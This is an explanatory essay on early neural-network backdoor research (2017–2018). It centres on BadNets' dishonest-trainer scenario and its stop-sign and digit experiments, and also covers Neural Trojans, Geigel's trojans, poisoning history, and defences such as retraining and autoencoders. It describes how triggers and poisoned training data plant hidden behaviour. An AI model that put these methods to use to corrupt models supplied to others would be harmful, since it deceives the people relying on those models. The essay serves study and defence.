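# Outsourced training as the founding scenario of neural trojan research, 2017–2018

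## Who trained neural networks in 2017, and what was known about corrupting them

A backdoor, or trojan, in a neural network is hidden behaviour that appears only on inputs an attacker has chosen. On all other inputs, the network works as its owner expects. The feature of the input that sets off the behaviour is called the trigger. For example, a sticker on a stop sign might make a classifier read it as a speed limit sign. Research on backdoors took off in 2017 and 2018 with a handful of papers, most of which started from a situation where one party needs a trained network and another trains it. *BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017) describes the best-known version, in which a user hires a trainer or downloads a finished model and gets a corrupted one. How realistic and how new this threat was depended on how people obtained neural networks at the time and what researchers already knew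 about sabotaging systems that learn from data.

### A network that reads digits

Programs that read handwritten digits are usually trained and tested on MNIST, a collection of 60,000 training images and 10,000 test images, each a grid of 28 by 28 grey pixels. A network receives each image as a list of 784 numbers between 0 and 1. The simplest network computes ten scores, one per digit, and its answer is the digit with the highest score. Each score is a weighted sum of the 784 numbers plus a constant, called a bias. The network therefore has 7,840 weights and ten biases, though people often call both "weights".

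Useful networks stack several such layers. Layer *i* takes the numbers *a*<sub>*i*−1</sub> from the layer below and computes *a*<sub>*i*</sub> = φ(*w*<sub>*i*</sub>*a*<sub>*i*−1</sub> + *b*<sub>*i*</sub>), where *w*<sub>*i*</sub> holds the layer's weights, *b*<sub>*i*</sub> its biases, and φ is a fixed nonlinear function. Without φ, the stack would be equivalent to a single weighted sum. People choose the architecture, which consists of the number of layers, their sizes and φ, but they don't set the weights by hand.

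To train a network, the trainer starts with random weights, runs labelled images through the network, measures how far the scores are from the right labels, and adjusts every weight in the direction that reduces the error. The adjustments, one per weight, are calculated from the gradient. Since a network can do well on images it has practically memorised, the owner keeps some labelled images out of training as a validation set. Accuracy on this set is a fair guide to accuracy on new digits of the same kind, but not on kinds the set lacks, such as a 7 with a bright dot in the corner. Nobody can work out what the network will do with the dot by reading its several thousand weights either.

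If the owner now wants to read letters, she can keep the early layers, which already respond to the strokes and edges found in letters, add a new last layer with 26 scores, and train only that layer. This is called fine-tuning or transfer learning, though some users retrain all the layers a little instead. The layers she keeps serve as a feature extractor, turning an image into a list of numbers that a small classifier then uses.

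Whether anyone could corrupt the digit reader depends on the threat model, which specifies who the attacker is, what the attacker knows and controls, and what the defender can check. The attacker might be a stranger who can only slip a few hundred mislabelled images into the training set, and who relies on an honest training run to turn them into something useful to him. Or the attacker might be the trainer, who can set the weights directly to any values he likes but has never seen the owner's validation set.

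### Why users handed training to others

Training a network to read digits takes minutes, but training one to classify photographs took much longer in 2017. According to *Neural Trojans* (2017), an early backdoor paper, training the image classifier ResNet on ImageNet, a very large photo collection, took a few weeks even with a state-of-the-art graphics processor (GPU), the kind of chip that did most of this work. Liu, Ma and colleagues gave a usual range of weeks to months in *Trojaning Attack on Neural Networks* (2018). Few individuals had that much computing power available, and most businesses didn't either.

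The large cloud companies sold the computing needed to train neural networks. Users of Google's Cloud Machine Learning Engine uploaded their training data and a model written for Google's TensorFlow software, and Google's computers ran the training. Microsoft offered Azure Batch AI Training, and Amazon offered a virtual machine with deep learning software already installed, for use on its rented hardware. Gu and colleagues classed all three as "machine learning as a service", the sale of training or prediction on a provider's computers. The grouping is a little loose, because a customer using Amazon's virtual machine ran the training herself, and Amazon would have had to tamper with a machine under her control to corrupt the result.

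Gu and colleagues cite a price spike as evidence that researchers relied on these services. Two days before the 2017 paper deadline for NIPS, the largest machine learning conference, the price of Amazon's p2.16xlarge, a machine with 16 GPUs, reached $144 an hour, the maximum possible. That is ten times the ordinary on-demand rate of $14.40 listed on Vantage's *p2.16xlarge* page. The difference suggests that $144 was a price on Amazon's spot market, where customers bid for machines and lose them when the going price exceeds their bid. Spot machines were normally cheaper than on-demand ones. *AWS P2 CUDA CuDNN TensorFlow* (2017), a set of setup notes, gives a lowest spot price of $0.20 an hour for a one-GPU machine that cost $0.90 on demand. *Analyzing AWS Spot Instance Pricing* (Wolski, Krintz and colleagues, 2018) reports that Amazon changed its pricing method in November 2017 so that spot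 prices would move more smoothly.

The price of $144 an hour is good evidence that researchers were short of GPUs and rented them in a hurry. It is weaker evidence that they outsourced training in the strict sense, where another party computes the weights, because the bidders were presumably renting hardware to run their own training.

The cheaper option was to skip most of the training by starting from a pretrained model. Anyone could download well-known image classifiers such as AlexNet, VGG and Inception, and fine-tuning one for a few hours on a single GPU often gave state-of-the-art results. People who published a model usually did not publish its training data, which Liu and colleagues attributed to privacy and copyright. So a downloader could typically measure the model's accuracy, but could not repeat the training to check whether it produced the same model.

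### Poisoning before 2017

Attacks on learning systems are older than deep learning, and spam filters were the first target. *BadNets* (Gu, Liu and colleagues, 2019), the journal version of the 2017 paper, uses a standard division of such attacks into exploratory ones, which alter the input to a trained model, and causative ones, which corrupt the training. Rewording spam until it gets past a filter is an exploratory attack, while data poisoning, which plants examples in the training set, is causative.

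Geigel (2014), in *Unsupervised Learning Trojan*, recounts how Nelson and colleagues showed that an attacker could train SpamBayes, a filter that learns from the mail it receives, to put legitimate mail in the spam folder, so that the user would have to look for it among the spam. A dishonest contractor, for example, could send spam full of words a competitor uses, so that the filter would also treat the competitor's messages as spam. Nelson and colleagues also described "pseudospam", built from trustworthy text such as news articles, which made the filter more likely to accept messages it should have stopped.

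Defences against network attacks had the same weakness. Polygraph derived signatures of worms (programs that spread by themselves) from traffic. Newsome and colleagues poisoned its training so that it missed real attacks and flagged harmless traffic. Chung and Mok got Autograph, a similar system that kept updating itself, to learn signatures that matched ordinary traffic. They called this an allergy attack.

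Some of this work concerned how much poisoned data an attacker needs. Nelson and Joseph (2006) studied a detector that flags anything farther than a distance *R* from the average of all the data it has seen. The attacker submits points just inside that boundary, and each one moves the average slightly in the direction he wants. With *n* points already in memory, the next one shifts the average by about *R*/*n*, and later ones by less and less. If no new honest data arrives, *k* attack points move the average by roughly *R* ln(1 + *k*/*n*), so the number of points needed grows exponentially with the distance the attacker wants to cover. Kloft and Laskov (2012) studied the more realistic case of a detector that holds only *n* points and discards old ones. Each attack point then keeps its full effect of about *R*/*n*, and the number needed grows only linearly.

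In nearly all of this literature, the attacker is an outsider who controls a fixed share of the training set, or some of the inputs to a model that keeps updating. The training algorithm runs as its owner intended. Gu and colleagues consider these assumptions sensible for models that are cheap to train, because nobody would bother to outsource those.

The damage also tended to be visible. In *Backdoor Attacks and Countermeasures on Deep Learning*, Gao, Doan and colleagues (2020) describe conventional poisoning as an attack on a model's overall accuracy, much like a denial of service, regardless of which classes are affected. That description is slightly too simple, because the pseudospam attack had a specific aim, and it does not fit the experiment that Gu and colleagues named as closest to their own.

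In *AUROR*, Shen, Tople and Saxena (2016) studied collaborative learning, in which many users train one network without showing each other their data. In their digit experiment, 30 users each held 2,000 MNIST images. Each user computed a gradient on their own images, added random noise for privacy, and sent the result to a server, which combined the contributions, updated the shared network and sent back the new weights. A malicious user who wanted the network to read 1s as 3s replaced all their other images with copies of their 1s, keeping the total at 2,000, and labelled every image 3. Shen and colleagues ran this attack for every pair of digits and for two pairs of German traffic signs.

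| Malicious users | Digits: average success | Digits: average loss of accuracy | Bicycle crossing read as wild animals: success (loss) | 20 km/h read as 80 km/h: success (loss) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 65% | 9 points | 31% (2 points) | 26% (2 points) |
| 20% | 91% | 16 points | 18% (3 points) | 17% (6 points) |
| 30% | 96% | 24 points | 79% (9 points) | 61% (10 points) |

The abstract gives a 99% success rate with 10% of the data poisoned, a best-case figure that Gu and colleagues repeat. With 10% of users malicious, the attack succeeded 94% of the time at turning 0 into 6 but only 3% of the time at turning 4 into 0, and it failed more than half the time on traffic signs.

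Gu and colleagues expected that a validation set would expose such an attack, so nobody would put the model into service. The attack uses no trigger, so the network trained on digits misreads ordinary 1s, which are common in the validation set. Always misreading one digit lowers total accuracy by about a tenth, and the measured losses were at least about that large, from a clean accuracy of 86%. With 43 kinds of traffic sign, though, each kind has much less effect on the total. Someone who looked only at overall accuracy might well miss a loss of 2 points, although checking the accuracy for each sign would have revealed it.

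Shen and colleagues also built a defence, Auror, which groups users by the gradients they send and expels those who keep landing in the minority group. In their tests, it found every malicious user when 10% to 30% of users were malicious. The defence works only if most users are honest and the server, which combines what they send into the final model, follows the rules even if it is curious about the data. A user who hires a single trainer can rely on neither condition, because there is no honest majority to compare the trainer with, and the party that computes the weights is the one under suspicion.

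### Geigel's trojans

Arturo Geigel, an engineer at the Polytechnic University of Puerto Rico, had already given the attacker control of training in "Neural network trojan", published in the *Journal of Computer Security* in 2013, four years before BadNets. His network does an ordinary job but also stores malicious code, encoded in its weights. When the network receives one specific input, modified software around it runs the network's output as a program.

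In Geigel's attack, one set of weights has to both generalise on the ordinary data and memorise the payload. Geigel tried this on synthetic data and on US congressional voting records. Different training settings put the same payload into different weights, which makes it very hard to find before the software decodes it. The assumptions listed in his 2014 dissertation favour the attacker, who controls the software development, training, testing and data encoding, and can correct in later processing whatever the network fails to reproduce.

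The attacker in the dissertation has much less of that control. The targets are three clustering algorithms, which sort unlabelled data into groups, so the attacker has no training set to prepare. He still has the source code and sees part of the data stream. He inserts points that form their own cluster, and the altered program decodes the payload from them.

BadNets cites neither work. Liu and colleagues cite both, and distinguish them from their own attack because Geigel's attacker intercepts the training phase and his network outputs encoded commands (their example deletes files). Their description of his work fits the 2013 paper better than the sequel. Liu and colleagues start from a model that someone else has already trained and published, and they need neither the original data nor access to the original training.

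Geigel's payload also differs from the backdoors of 2017 in that it does nothing until tampered software decodes and runs it, so a user who loaded the same weights into clean software would be safe from it. In the 2017 backdoors, the harm is the wrong answer itself, and the weights alone are enough to produce it. In terms of who controls the training, however, Geigel's 2013 attacker is closer to the dishonest trainer in BadNets than any spammer was.

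### Adversarial examples

Most security research on deep learning in 2017 concerned adversarial examples, which Szegedy and colleagues first reported in 2013. To make one, the attacker computes a change to an input that is too slight to notice but causes an honestly trained network to get the input wrong. A backdoor, by contrast, requires a maliciously trained network, but the attacker can choose the trigger freely and use the same one on any input.

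The closest overlap is the universal adversarial patch, a single pattern that fools a network that has not been tampered with on many different inputs. Gao and colleagues liken it to a "ghost" backdoor, but the attacker is limited to patterns the network is already vulnerable to, and the patch usually works less often than a trigger does.

Gu and colleagues expected backdoors to remain possible even if adversarial examples could be prevented. Adversarial examples exploit what amounts to a bug, but a backdoor uses a neural network's normal ability to recognise some property of its inputs and process those inputs differently.

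## BadNets: the hired trainer who returns a corrupted model (August 2017)

Gu and colleagues at New York University posted the first version of *BadNets* in August 2017. They call a network a BadNet if its trainer has deliberately given it a backdoor. Dolan-Gavitt explained the motive in Quartz's *Researchers built an invisible back door to hack AI's decisions*, published the same month. He said people were outsourcing more and more of their training, and this "set off alarm bells". The group considered that a dishonest cloud provider could sell a corrupted network, and that a hacker could break into an honest provider's server and swap the network there, or upload a corrupted one for anyone to use.

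BadNets describes two scenarios. In the first, called fully outsourced training, the user uses the returned network without retraining it. In the second, she downloads a network and retrains part of it before using it. BadNets showed that a backdoor in a US traffic-sign network could survive when the network was retrained to recognize Swedish signs.

### The deal between user and trainer

The user has a set of labelled images, *D*<sub>train</sub>, and has chosen an architecture. She sends both to the trainer. If he is honest, he looks for the weights that make the total error on her images as small as possible:

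Θ<sup>∗</sup> = argmin<sub>Θ</sub> Σ<sub>*i*</sub> *L*(*F*<sub>Θ</sub>(*x*<sub>*i*</sub>), *z*<sub>*i*</sub>)

Here *F*<sub>Θ</sub> is the network with weights and biases Θ, *x*<sub>*i*</sub> is an image, *z*<sub>*i*</sub> is its correct label, and *L* is a number that grows as the network's scores get farther from that label. Nobody can solve this problem exactly for a network of useful size. Trainers settle for weights that are good enough, and even an honest trainer who runs the training twice from different random starts ends up with different weights. So the user has no single correct answer to compare with the weights she gets back.

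She does not fully trust the trainer, and has kept a validation set, *D*<sub>valid</sub>, to herself. When he returns weights Θ′, she measures the network's accuracy *A* on it and accepts the work only if

*A*(*F*<sub>Θ′</sub>, *D*<sub>valid</sub>) ≥ *a*<sup>∗</sup>

The threshold *a*<sup>∗</sup> might come from her knowledge of the task, from a simpler model she trained herself, or from the contract with the trainer.

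A dishonest trainer returns other weights, Θ<sup>adv</sup>, and has two goals. He has to pass the test:

*A*(*F*<sub>Θ<sup>adv</sup></sub>, *D*<sub>valid</sub>) ≥ *a*<sup>∗</sup>

He also wants the backdoor to work. Let *P*(*x*) be 1 if the input *x* contains the trigger and 0 if it does not, and let *l*(*x*) be the answer he wants for *x*. Then for every *x* with *P*(*x*) = 1,

argmax *F*<sub>Θ<sup>adv</sup></sub>(*x*) = *l*(*x*) ≠ argmax *F*<sub>Θ<sup>∗</sup></sub>(*x*)

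where argmax picks out the class with the highest score. In words, the corrupted network gives the attacker's answer on every input with the trigger, and an honestly trained network would have answered differently. In a targeted attack he chooses *l*(*x*) in advance, for example "speed limit" for every stop sign with a sticker. In an untargeted attack any wrong answer will do.

Gu and colleagues let the trainer make any change to the training procedure. He may add images with labels of his own choosing, change settings such as the learning rate (the size of each adjustment to the weights) or the batch size (the number of images used for each adjustment), or skip training and set the weights by hand. He may not change the architecture, because the user specified it and would easily notice a change. He also never sees *D*<sub>valid</sub>.

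That last restriction hinders him little. He holds the training images, which presumably come from the same source as the validation images, so he can set some aside to estimate the model's validation score. The two goals also barely conflict, since no image in *D*<sub>valid</sub> contains the trigger.

She could test for triggers by guesswork, but this gets harder as the possible triggers become more complex. If she suspected a single bright pixel in a 28 by 28 image, she could quickly try all 784 positions. A 3 by 3 patch of black and white pixels has 512 patterns and 676 positions, or about 346,000 combinations, and a trigger in a colour photograph can be a picture of anything.

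### Two networks folded into one

A trainer who was free to alter the architecture would have an easy job. Gu and colleagues describe the construction for digits. He trains one copy of the network, *N*<sub>1</sub>, on the right labels and a second copy, *N*<sub>2</sub>, on the labels he wants when the trigger is present. A third network looks for the trigger and decides which of the two answers goes out. As a formula,

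output(*x*) = (1 − *P*(*x*)) · *N*<sub>1</sub>(*x*) + *P*(*x*) · *N*<sub>2</sub>(*x*)

The user would receive a network more than twice the size of the one she ordered. The experiments tested whether the single network she specified could do the work of all three with only its weights changed.

A simplified case makes it plausible that it can. In a network without convolutions, one neuron in the first layer could output max(0, 10*c* − 5), where *c* is the brightness of the bottom right pixel. That pixel is always dark in MNIST, so the neuron outputs 0 on every ordinary digit and its outgoing weights have no effect. The trainer can therefore set those weights to strongly favour the answer 5, so that a bright corner pixel (*c* = 1) makes the network classify any digit as a 5. The only drawback is that this neuron no longer helps with ordinary digits. To make the network misclassify only 1s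 as 5s, a neuron in a later layer has to respond to the bright pixel and the shape of a 1 together, and networks routinely learn such combinations.

### Ninety ways to misread a digit

For the digit experiment, the group used a standard convolutional network. Its first two layers slide small grids of weights, called filters, across the image and record how strongly each part matches them. Two ordinary layers follow. Trained without tampering, the network classified 99.5% of MNIST digits correctly.

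The group tried two triggers: a single bright pixel in the bottom right corner and a small pattern of bright pixels in the same place. They first checked that no ordinary image was bright there. To plant either trigger, they copied a random fraction *p* of the training images, added the trigger to the copies, and gave the copies the labels the attacker wanted. They then added the copies to the original training set and retrained the network on the combined set.

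In the single-target attack, Gu and colleagues trained a network to read one digit *i* as another digit *j* when the bright pixel was present, with a separate network for each of the 90 possible pairs. On ordinary digits, the corrupted networks had error rates between 0.45% and 0.67%, compared with 0.5% for the honestly trained network. On digits with the trigger, the attack's highest failure rate was 0.09%, when turning 1s into 5s. MNIST's test set contains 1,135 ones, so that rate probably represents a single image.

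The all-to-all attack is harder to learn, because the network must recognize every digit and, when the trigger is present, output the next one up. It worked nearly as well. The corrupted network's average error was 0.56% on digits with the trigger and 0.48% on ordinary digits, where the honestly trained network's was 0.50%. The digit 9 was the hardest for the honestly trained network, with an error of 1.19%. The corrupted network got 0.99% of 9s wrong, with or without the trigger. Most of its errors on triggered images are probably on hard-to-read digits that any network gets wrong.

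The first-layer filters gave some idea of how the network did it. The group examined two all-to-all networks, one for each trigger, and in both, some filters had apparently specialised in detecting the trigger. Ordinary training produced these filters without the trainer designing them, because they reduced the error on the poisoned set.

Gu and colleagues also varied the share of poisoned images. A larger share made the backdoor more reliable and the network slightly worse at ordinary digits. Their chart covers shares of 10%, 33% (*p* = ½) and 50% (*p* = 1). Every error rate on it is around 1% or lower, and 10% was enough for the attack to succeed. For MNIST's 60,000 training images, a 10% share means adding roughly 6,700 poisoned copies, which lengthens each pass through the data by about a ninth, a small addition for a trainer already being paid to run the job.

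### Stop signs

Digits on a black background are an easy case because the trigger is always in the same place and nothing else ever appears there. The second experiment used 8,612 photographs from a car-mounted camera, in which US traffic signs appear at many sizes and angles. The system was Faster R-CNN, then a leading object detector. One part turns the photograph into features, another proposes regions that might contain an object, and a third classifies each region as a stop sign, a speed limit sign, a warning sign or no sign.

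The triggers were a yellow square, a picture of a bomb and a picture of a flower, each about the size of a Post-it note and placed near the bottom of the sign. The data included boxes marking where each sign was, so the group could paste the sticker in the right place and scale it to the sign. The data didn't include the sign's angle, so they ignored it. For each trigger, they trained a network to read stop signs with the sticker as speed-limit signs.

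| Network | Stop signs correct | Speed limits correct | Warnings correct | Average | Stickered stop signs read as speed limits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | 89.7% | 88.3% | 91.0% | 90.0% | not given |
| Yellow square | 87.8% | 82.9% | 93.3% | 89.3% | 90.3% |
| Bomb | 88.4% | 76.3% | 91.4% | 87.1% | 94.2% |
| Flower | 89.9% | 84.7% | 93.1% | 90.2% | 93.7% |

The missing entry matters because a sticker can also confuse an honestly trained network. In a new run of the experiment with the code that Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg later released, the honestly trained network classified fewer than 1.5% of stickered stop signs as speed limits. Success rates above 90% are therefore due to the backdoor. They still fall short of the formal goal, which requires the attacker's answer on every input with the trigger.

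Three more networks were trained to give a random wrong class for any sign with a sticker. With the yellow square, accuracy on stickered signs fell to 1.3%, while the honest network still classified 82.0% of them correctly. The honest network scored 90.0% without stickers, so its 8-point drop suggests roughly how much a sticker reduces accuracy just by covering part of a sign.

The group then put a yellow Post-it note on a real stop sign near their office and photographed it. The corrupted network classified it as a speed limit sign with 95% confidence. This shows that a backdoor learned from digitally pasted squares can also respond to a physical object in a photograph. But one photograph of one sign is not enough to tell how often the trick would work from a moving car, at a distance or in the rain.

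### Would the user have accepted?

Suppose the user's own small model gets 85% of signs right, and she asks the trainer for 3 points more, so that *a*<sup>∗</sup> = 88%. An honestly trained network passes with 90.0%, as do the yellow square network with 89.3% and the flower network with 90.2%. The bomb network fails with 87.1%. All four would have passed if she had asked for 87%.

A stricter threshold does not help much. At 90.1%, she would reject the honest network and accept the flower one. If she has 1,000 validation signs and the true accuracy is 90%, the measured accuracy also has a standard error of √(0.9 × 0.1 / 1,000), or a little under 1 point. The gap between the honest network and the yellow square network is only 0.7 points, too small for her to detect reliably.

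The bomb network got only 76.3% of speed limit signs right, 12 points below the honest network. That drop takes only 2.8 points off the average over all signs, because speed limits make up only about 23% of them. The published averages evidently count every sign equally, since weights of about 30% for stop signs, 23% for speed limits and 47% for warnings reproduce all four averages in the table to within a tenth of a point. With 1,000 validation signs, about 230 would be speed limits, and the standard error for those alone would be roughly 2 points, so a 12-point difference would stand out clearly.

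The user has no honestly trained network to compare with. She would see 76.3% accuracy for speed limits beside 88.4% and 91.4% for the other kinds, and she might reasonably conclude that speed limit signs are harder to read. Only a separate threshold for each class would have forced her to reject the network. Even then, the trainer could have sent the flower network instead, which lost 3.6 points on speed limits and gained slightly on everything else.

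The backdoor may not have caused the 12-point loss. Gu and colleagues published a new run with their code, using a slightly different split of the photographs into training and test sets. In that run, the bomb network classified 84.1% of speed-limit signs correctly, compared with 83.3% for the clean network, and the attack still worked on 91.9% of stickered stop signs. A per-class check might therefore have caught the first bomb network, but it would not have caught the second.

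### The later versions

The work appeared in December 2017 as a four-page paper at a NIPS workshop on machine learning and computer security, where Garg gave a talk on it. It won the workshop's best attack paper award (NYU, *Best attack paper award at NIPS ML'Sec17*). The group revised the long preprint in March 2019 and kept its title, *Identifying Vulnerabilities in the Machine Learning Model Supply Chain*.

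The journal version appeared in *IEEE Access* the same year with a fourth author, Kang Liu, and the subtitle *Evaluating Backdooring Attacks on Deep Neural Networks*. The experiments are the same. Gu and colleagues gave the clean error on digits as a range, 0.45% to 0.67%, instead of the preprint's difference from the honest network (at most 0.17 points worse, at best 0.05 points better). They also drew a clearer picture of the forbidden parallel network, discussed the first defences, linked to their code, and added the Keras library to an audit of model repositories that had covered only the Caffe Model Zoo.

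### The power the trainer had and the power he used

The BadNets threat model lets the trainer do anything to the weights. In the digit and traffic-sign experiments, the trainer adds mislabelled images to the training set and then trains more or less normally, although some of the digit attacks converge only after the trainer changes the learning rate and batch size. BadNets edits weights directly only in the Swedish-sign experiment, to strengthen a backdoor that poisoned images had already created.

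Hong, Carlini and Kurakin (2021) observed in *Handcrafted Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* that Gu and colleagues had introduced the supply-chain attacker, but that "their attack itself *poisons* the training data", as did the attacks in the papers that followed. They argued that the literature had therefore underestimated this attacker, and they built backdoors by changing the weights of trained networks without any further training.

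The mismatch has led later papers to classify BadNets differently. *BackdoorBench* (2024), a large comparison of attacks and defences, separates attackers who can only change the data from those who also control the training, and puts BadNets in the first group. *Countering Backdoor Attacks in Image Recognition* (2024) has a category named "outsourced training" but lists BadNets under data poisoning. *Clean-image Backdoor Attacks* (2024) describes BadNets as an attack in which the user has outsourced training to an attacker who can manipulate it freely. This last description follows the scenario the paper assumes, while the other two classify BadNets by what its attack requires.

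By 2026 the name "BadNets" often meant little more than a trigger. In *Hierarchical Graph Metanetworks* (2026), a BadNets attack means stamping a white patch in the corner of between 5% and 50% of the training images, relabelling them, and training "as usual", with no dishonest trainer involved. *Everyone's a little bit racist* (2026) calls BadNets a canonical case of an attack through altered training data. The original scenario is still in use, often in papers that don't need the label. *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (2026), a theoretical paper, starts from clients who outsource training to a provider whose work they cannot fully check. *Removing the Trigger, Not the Backdoor* (2026) repeats the mismatch between scenario and attack. In one of its scenarios, a user has data and an architecture but lacks the computing power, yet the paper's attack leaves the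 training procedure completely standard.

The 2017 results suggest, but don't establish, that a much weaker attacker who can only slip images into someone else's training set might also succeed. The smallest poisoned share in the chart was 10%, which is a lot to get past the owner unnoticed, and such an attacker could not have adjusted the settings when training failed to converge. The results also don't show the most a hired trainer could do. A trainer could write a backdoor directly into the weights, and a method that reliably finds backdoors learned from poisoned images may still miss it.

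The scenario also determines where the evidence is. When a stranger poisons the user's data, she has the bad images and could in principle find them. A hired trainer adds them to his own copy of the data, so hers is unchanged and she receives only the model's weights.

### What the scenario takes for granted

The formulas state only some of the paper's assumptions. Later researchers kept some of the following and dropped others:

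- The trainer is the only suspect. The user's data are clean and so are her intentions.
- The user fixes the architecture and inspects what she gets back closely enough to notice an extra layer.
- Otherwise she checks one number, the accuracy on clean images that the trainer has not seen. She does not examine the weights or the activity of individual neurons, and she has no example of the trigger. In the traffic-sign networks such an examination might have paid off, since Gu and colleagues found three groups of neurons in the last convolutional layer that were active only when a sticker was present. They knew which sticker to use, however.
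- She cannot afford to train a second network for comparison.
- The trainer knows the architecture and all of the training data, because the user sent them to him.
- Someone can put the trigger in front of the finished network. For a traffic sign, this takes a sticker and a minute at the roadside. For a network that reads scanned forms inside a company, the attacker needs a way to get a marked form into the pile, and if he has none, the backdoor is of no use to him.
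- The harm is a wrong label from a classifier.
- The trigger is a fixed, visible mark, and the attacker relabels the poisoned images to match his aim. This holds for the experiments only. In the threat model, *P*(*x*) can be any property of the input that a network is able to detect, including one that a person looking at the image would never notice.

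## The untrusted vendor and the untrusted training program (autumn 2017)

In the two months after BadNets appeared, two other groups published their own versions of the dishonest supplier scenario. In one, the supplier sells a finished network, while in the other it provides only a training program, which the user runs on her own data and computer. Neither paper cites BadNets, so the three groups probably arrived at the idea separately.

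### A network bought like a chip design

Yuntao Liu, Yang Xie and Ankur Srivastava of the University of Maryland posted *Neural Trojans* in October 2017. In their scenario, a user designing an access control system needs a network that recognises the faces of people who may enter. She buys one from a vendor, just as chip designers buy intellectual property (IP) cores, which are ready-made blocks of circuitry that they place in their own designs. A dishonest vendor could train the network to mistake a spy for someone with legitimate access.

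Chip designers knew this problem as the hardware trojan, a malicious change to a circuit that makes it misbehave under certain conditions. A typical trojan has one circuit that waits for the trigger and another, tiny one that then disrupts the chip, steals information or alters the data it sends, according to the UIC news item *Partin-Vaisband receives NSF CAREER grant*. Both circuits are hard to find because a chip may contain billions of logic gates.

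Outsourcing gives the attacker an opportunity. Only a few factories can make advanced chips, so most companies send their designs to one of them and have to trust it. Using cores bought from other companies introduces the risk earlier, at the design stage. Takshashila's *A Survey of Chip Based Hardware Backdoors* (2024) rates that stage as particularly vulnerable, partly for this reason.

The Maryland group carried over two properties of hardware trojans: ordinary testing is unlikely to reveal them, and the rare trigger makes a chip behave very differently from a clean one. The group considered only trojans in a network's weights, since existing hardware methods could be used to look for one in the circuitry. HAMLOCK, a later attack, uses both the network and the chip. A few altered neurons signal that the trigger is present, and circuits in the chip change the answer, according to Help Net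 Security's *A hardware neural network backdoor that hides in plain sight*.

Liu, Xie and Srivastava also named two differences that make a trojan harder to find in a network than in a chip. First, even a clean network makes mistakes. A chip that adds two numbers wrongly is faulty, but a good digit reader might misread one digit in fifty, so its owner has no reason to suspect sabotage each time. Second, chip testers can compare a suspect chip with a "golden chip", a copy known to be clean, but the user has no clean network to compare hers with because she bought it when she could not build one herself.

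### Printed fours

The group experimented on a small network that classifies MNIST digits, with one layer of 300 neurons between the 784 inputs and the ten outputs. The triggers were images of the digit 4 printed in computer fonts. The group added 864 of these to the 60,000 handwritten training digits and gave them all the label the attacker wanted. They trained ten corrupted networks, one for each possible label, and a clean one for comparison.

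On 152 other printed 4s, the corrupted networks gave the attacker's answer 99.2% of the time on average. Their clean accuracy averaged 97.77%, compared with 97.97% for the clean network, or about 20 fewer correct answers on the 10,000-image test set. The printed 4s made up 1.4% of the training images, compared with a minimum of 10% in the BadNets digit chart, although the triggers are too different for a direct comparison. One of the ten labels was "4", the correct answer, so the network trained with that label had learned nothing harmful, but leaving it out would barely change the average.

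A printed 4 is a different kind of image from the user's test images, whereas a BadNets trigger is a mark that the attacker adds to an ordinary input. The Maryland group argued that the trigger has to be a different kind of image, because one that resembled the test images would turn up in the user's tests and lower the measured accuracy. BadNets met the same requirement with a patch that never occurs in ordinary images.

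The choice of trigger affects what the attacker can do. A spy whose own face is the trigger doesn't need a sticker that a guard might notice. But with this kind of trigger, the attacker cannot make the network misread a handwritten 7, as he could by adding a bright pixel to it. An honest user might also accidentally set off the trojan by scanning a printed form.

### Three defences and their costs

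*Neural Trojans* also tests three defences, all of which assume that the user has plenty of ordinary data.

Anomaly detection is meant to block unusual inputs before they reach the network. The user has no examples of the trigger to train a detector on, so she trains ten simple classifiers, each to recognise one digit, and rejects any image that none of them recognises. With decision trees, which classify by a series of yes-or-no rules, this caught 99.8% of the printed 4s but also rejected 12.2% of ordinary digits. Support vector machines, another standard kind of classifier, did worse, catching 72.6% of the printed 4s and rejecting 13.4% of ordinary digits. If one input in a thousand contained a trigger, the decision trees would raise about 122 false alarms for every trigger they caught. The group recommended decision trees only where a triggered trojan would be very damaging and the user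 could tolerate false alarms.

In retraining, the user continues the vendor's training with only ordinary digits, hoping to remove the network's response to the trigger. After retraining on 12,000 labelled images, a fifth of the original number, the attack succeeded only 5.9% of the time. Accuracy on ordinary digits fell by about 2 points. The clean network lost about as much when retrained, so a cautious user loses accuracy even if her vendor was honest. She also needs to be able to change the network's weights, and the vendor may have fixed them in hardware.

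The last defence, which doesn't require access to the weights, passes every input through an autoencoder before it reaches the network. An autoencoder is a network that learns to reproduce its input after squeezing it through a narrow middle layer. One trained on handwritten digits reproduces them well but distorts other images. With this defence, 90.2% of the printed 4s no longer set off the trojan. The corrupted networks' accuracy fell by 2.36 points to 95.41%, which roughly doubled their errors. The clean network lost 1 point.

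Retraining and the autoencoder probably worked better than these success rates suggest. Each of the ten networks had a different target label, and a clean network assigns every image one of those ten labels. Tested in the same way, a clean network would match the attacker's target in exactly one case out of ten by coincidence. The 9.8% of attacks that survived the autoencoder is therefore about what one would expect with no trojan at all, and the 5.9% that survived retraining is lower still. The group's other figures are consistent with this: with the autoencoder in place, the corrupted networks assigned the same label as the clean one to 96.8% of the printed 4s.

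The test was easy, however. The vendor did nothing to help the trojan survive, and a printed 4 is conspicuous among handwritten digits. The user was also unusually well equipped. With 60,000 labelled digits and the means to train an autoencoder, she could have trained this small network without the vendor. Retraining became half of Fine-Pruning, a better-known defence from 2018.

### From watermarks to stolen data

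The Maryland group took their idea from a harmless use of the same freedom. In *Embedding Watermarks into Deep Neural Networks*, Uchida, Nagai and colleagues (2017) wanted to let a network's owner prove that a copy was hers. *Neural Trojans* describes their watermark as a set of inputs with prearranged outputs, which would make it a benign backdoor, but Uchida and colleagues embedded it in the model's weights. Watermarks based on prearranged outputs do exist, and *Robust Membership Encoding* (2019) lists them separately from those in the weights.

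Their watermark is a string of bits. The owner keeps a secret table of random numbers *X*. Bit *j* is 1 if the weighted sum Σ<sub>*i*</sub> *X*<sub>*ji*</sub>*w*<sub>*i*</sub> of certain network weights *w*<sub>*i*</sub> is at least zero, and 0 otherwise. During training, an extra term in the error pushes each sum to the correct side of zero. A network with a 256-bit watermark got 7.97% of its test images wrong, compared with 8.04% for one without. The network could store information unrelated to its task, and testing its accuracy did not reveal this.

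Song, Ristenpart and Shmatikov (2017), in *Machine Learning Models that Remember Too Much*, showed how a supplier of training code could use that spare room to steal data. In their scenario, a user has private data, such as medical images, but can't write a training program, so she uses someone else's. She might download a library, or pay for a program on Algorithmia, a marketplace that could run it on her data with internet access switched off. The supplier sees neither the data nor the training, and his code can't contact him. Only the finished model gets out, so the code has to hide the data in it.

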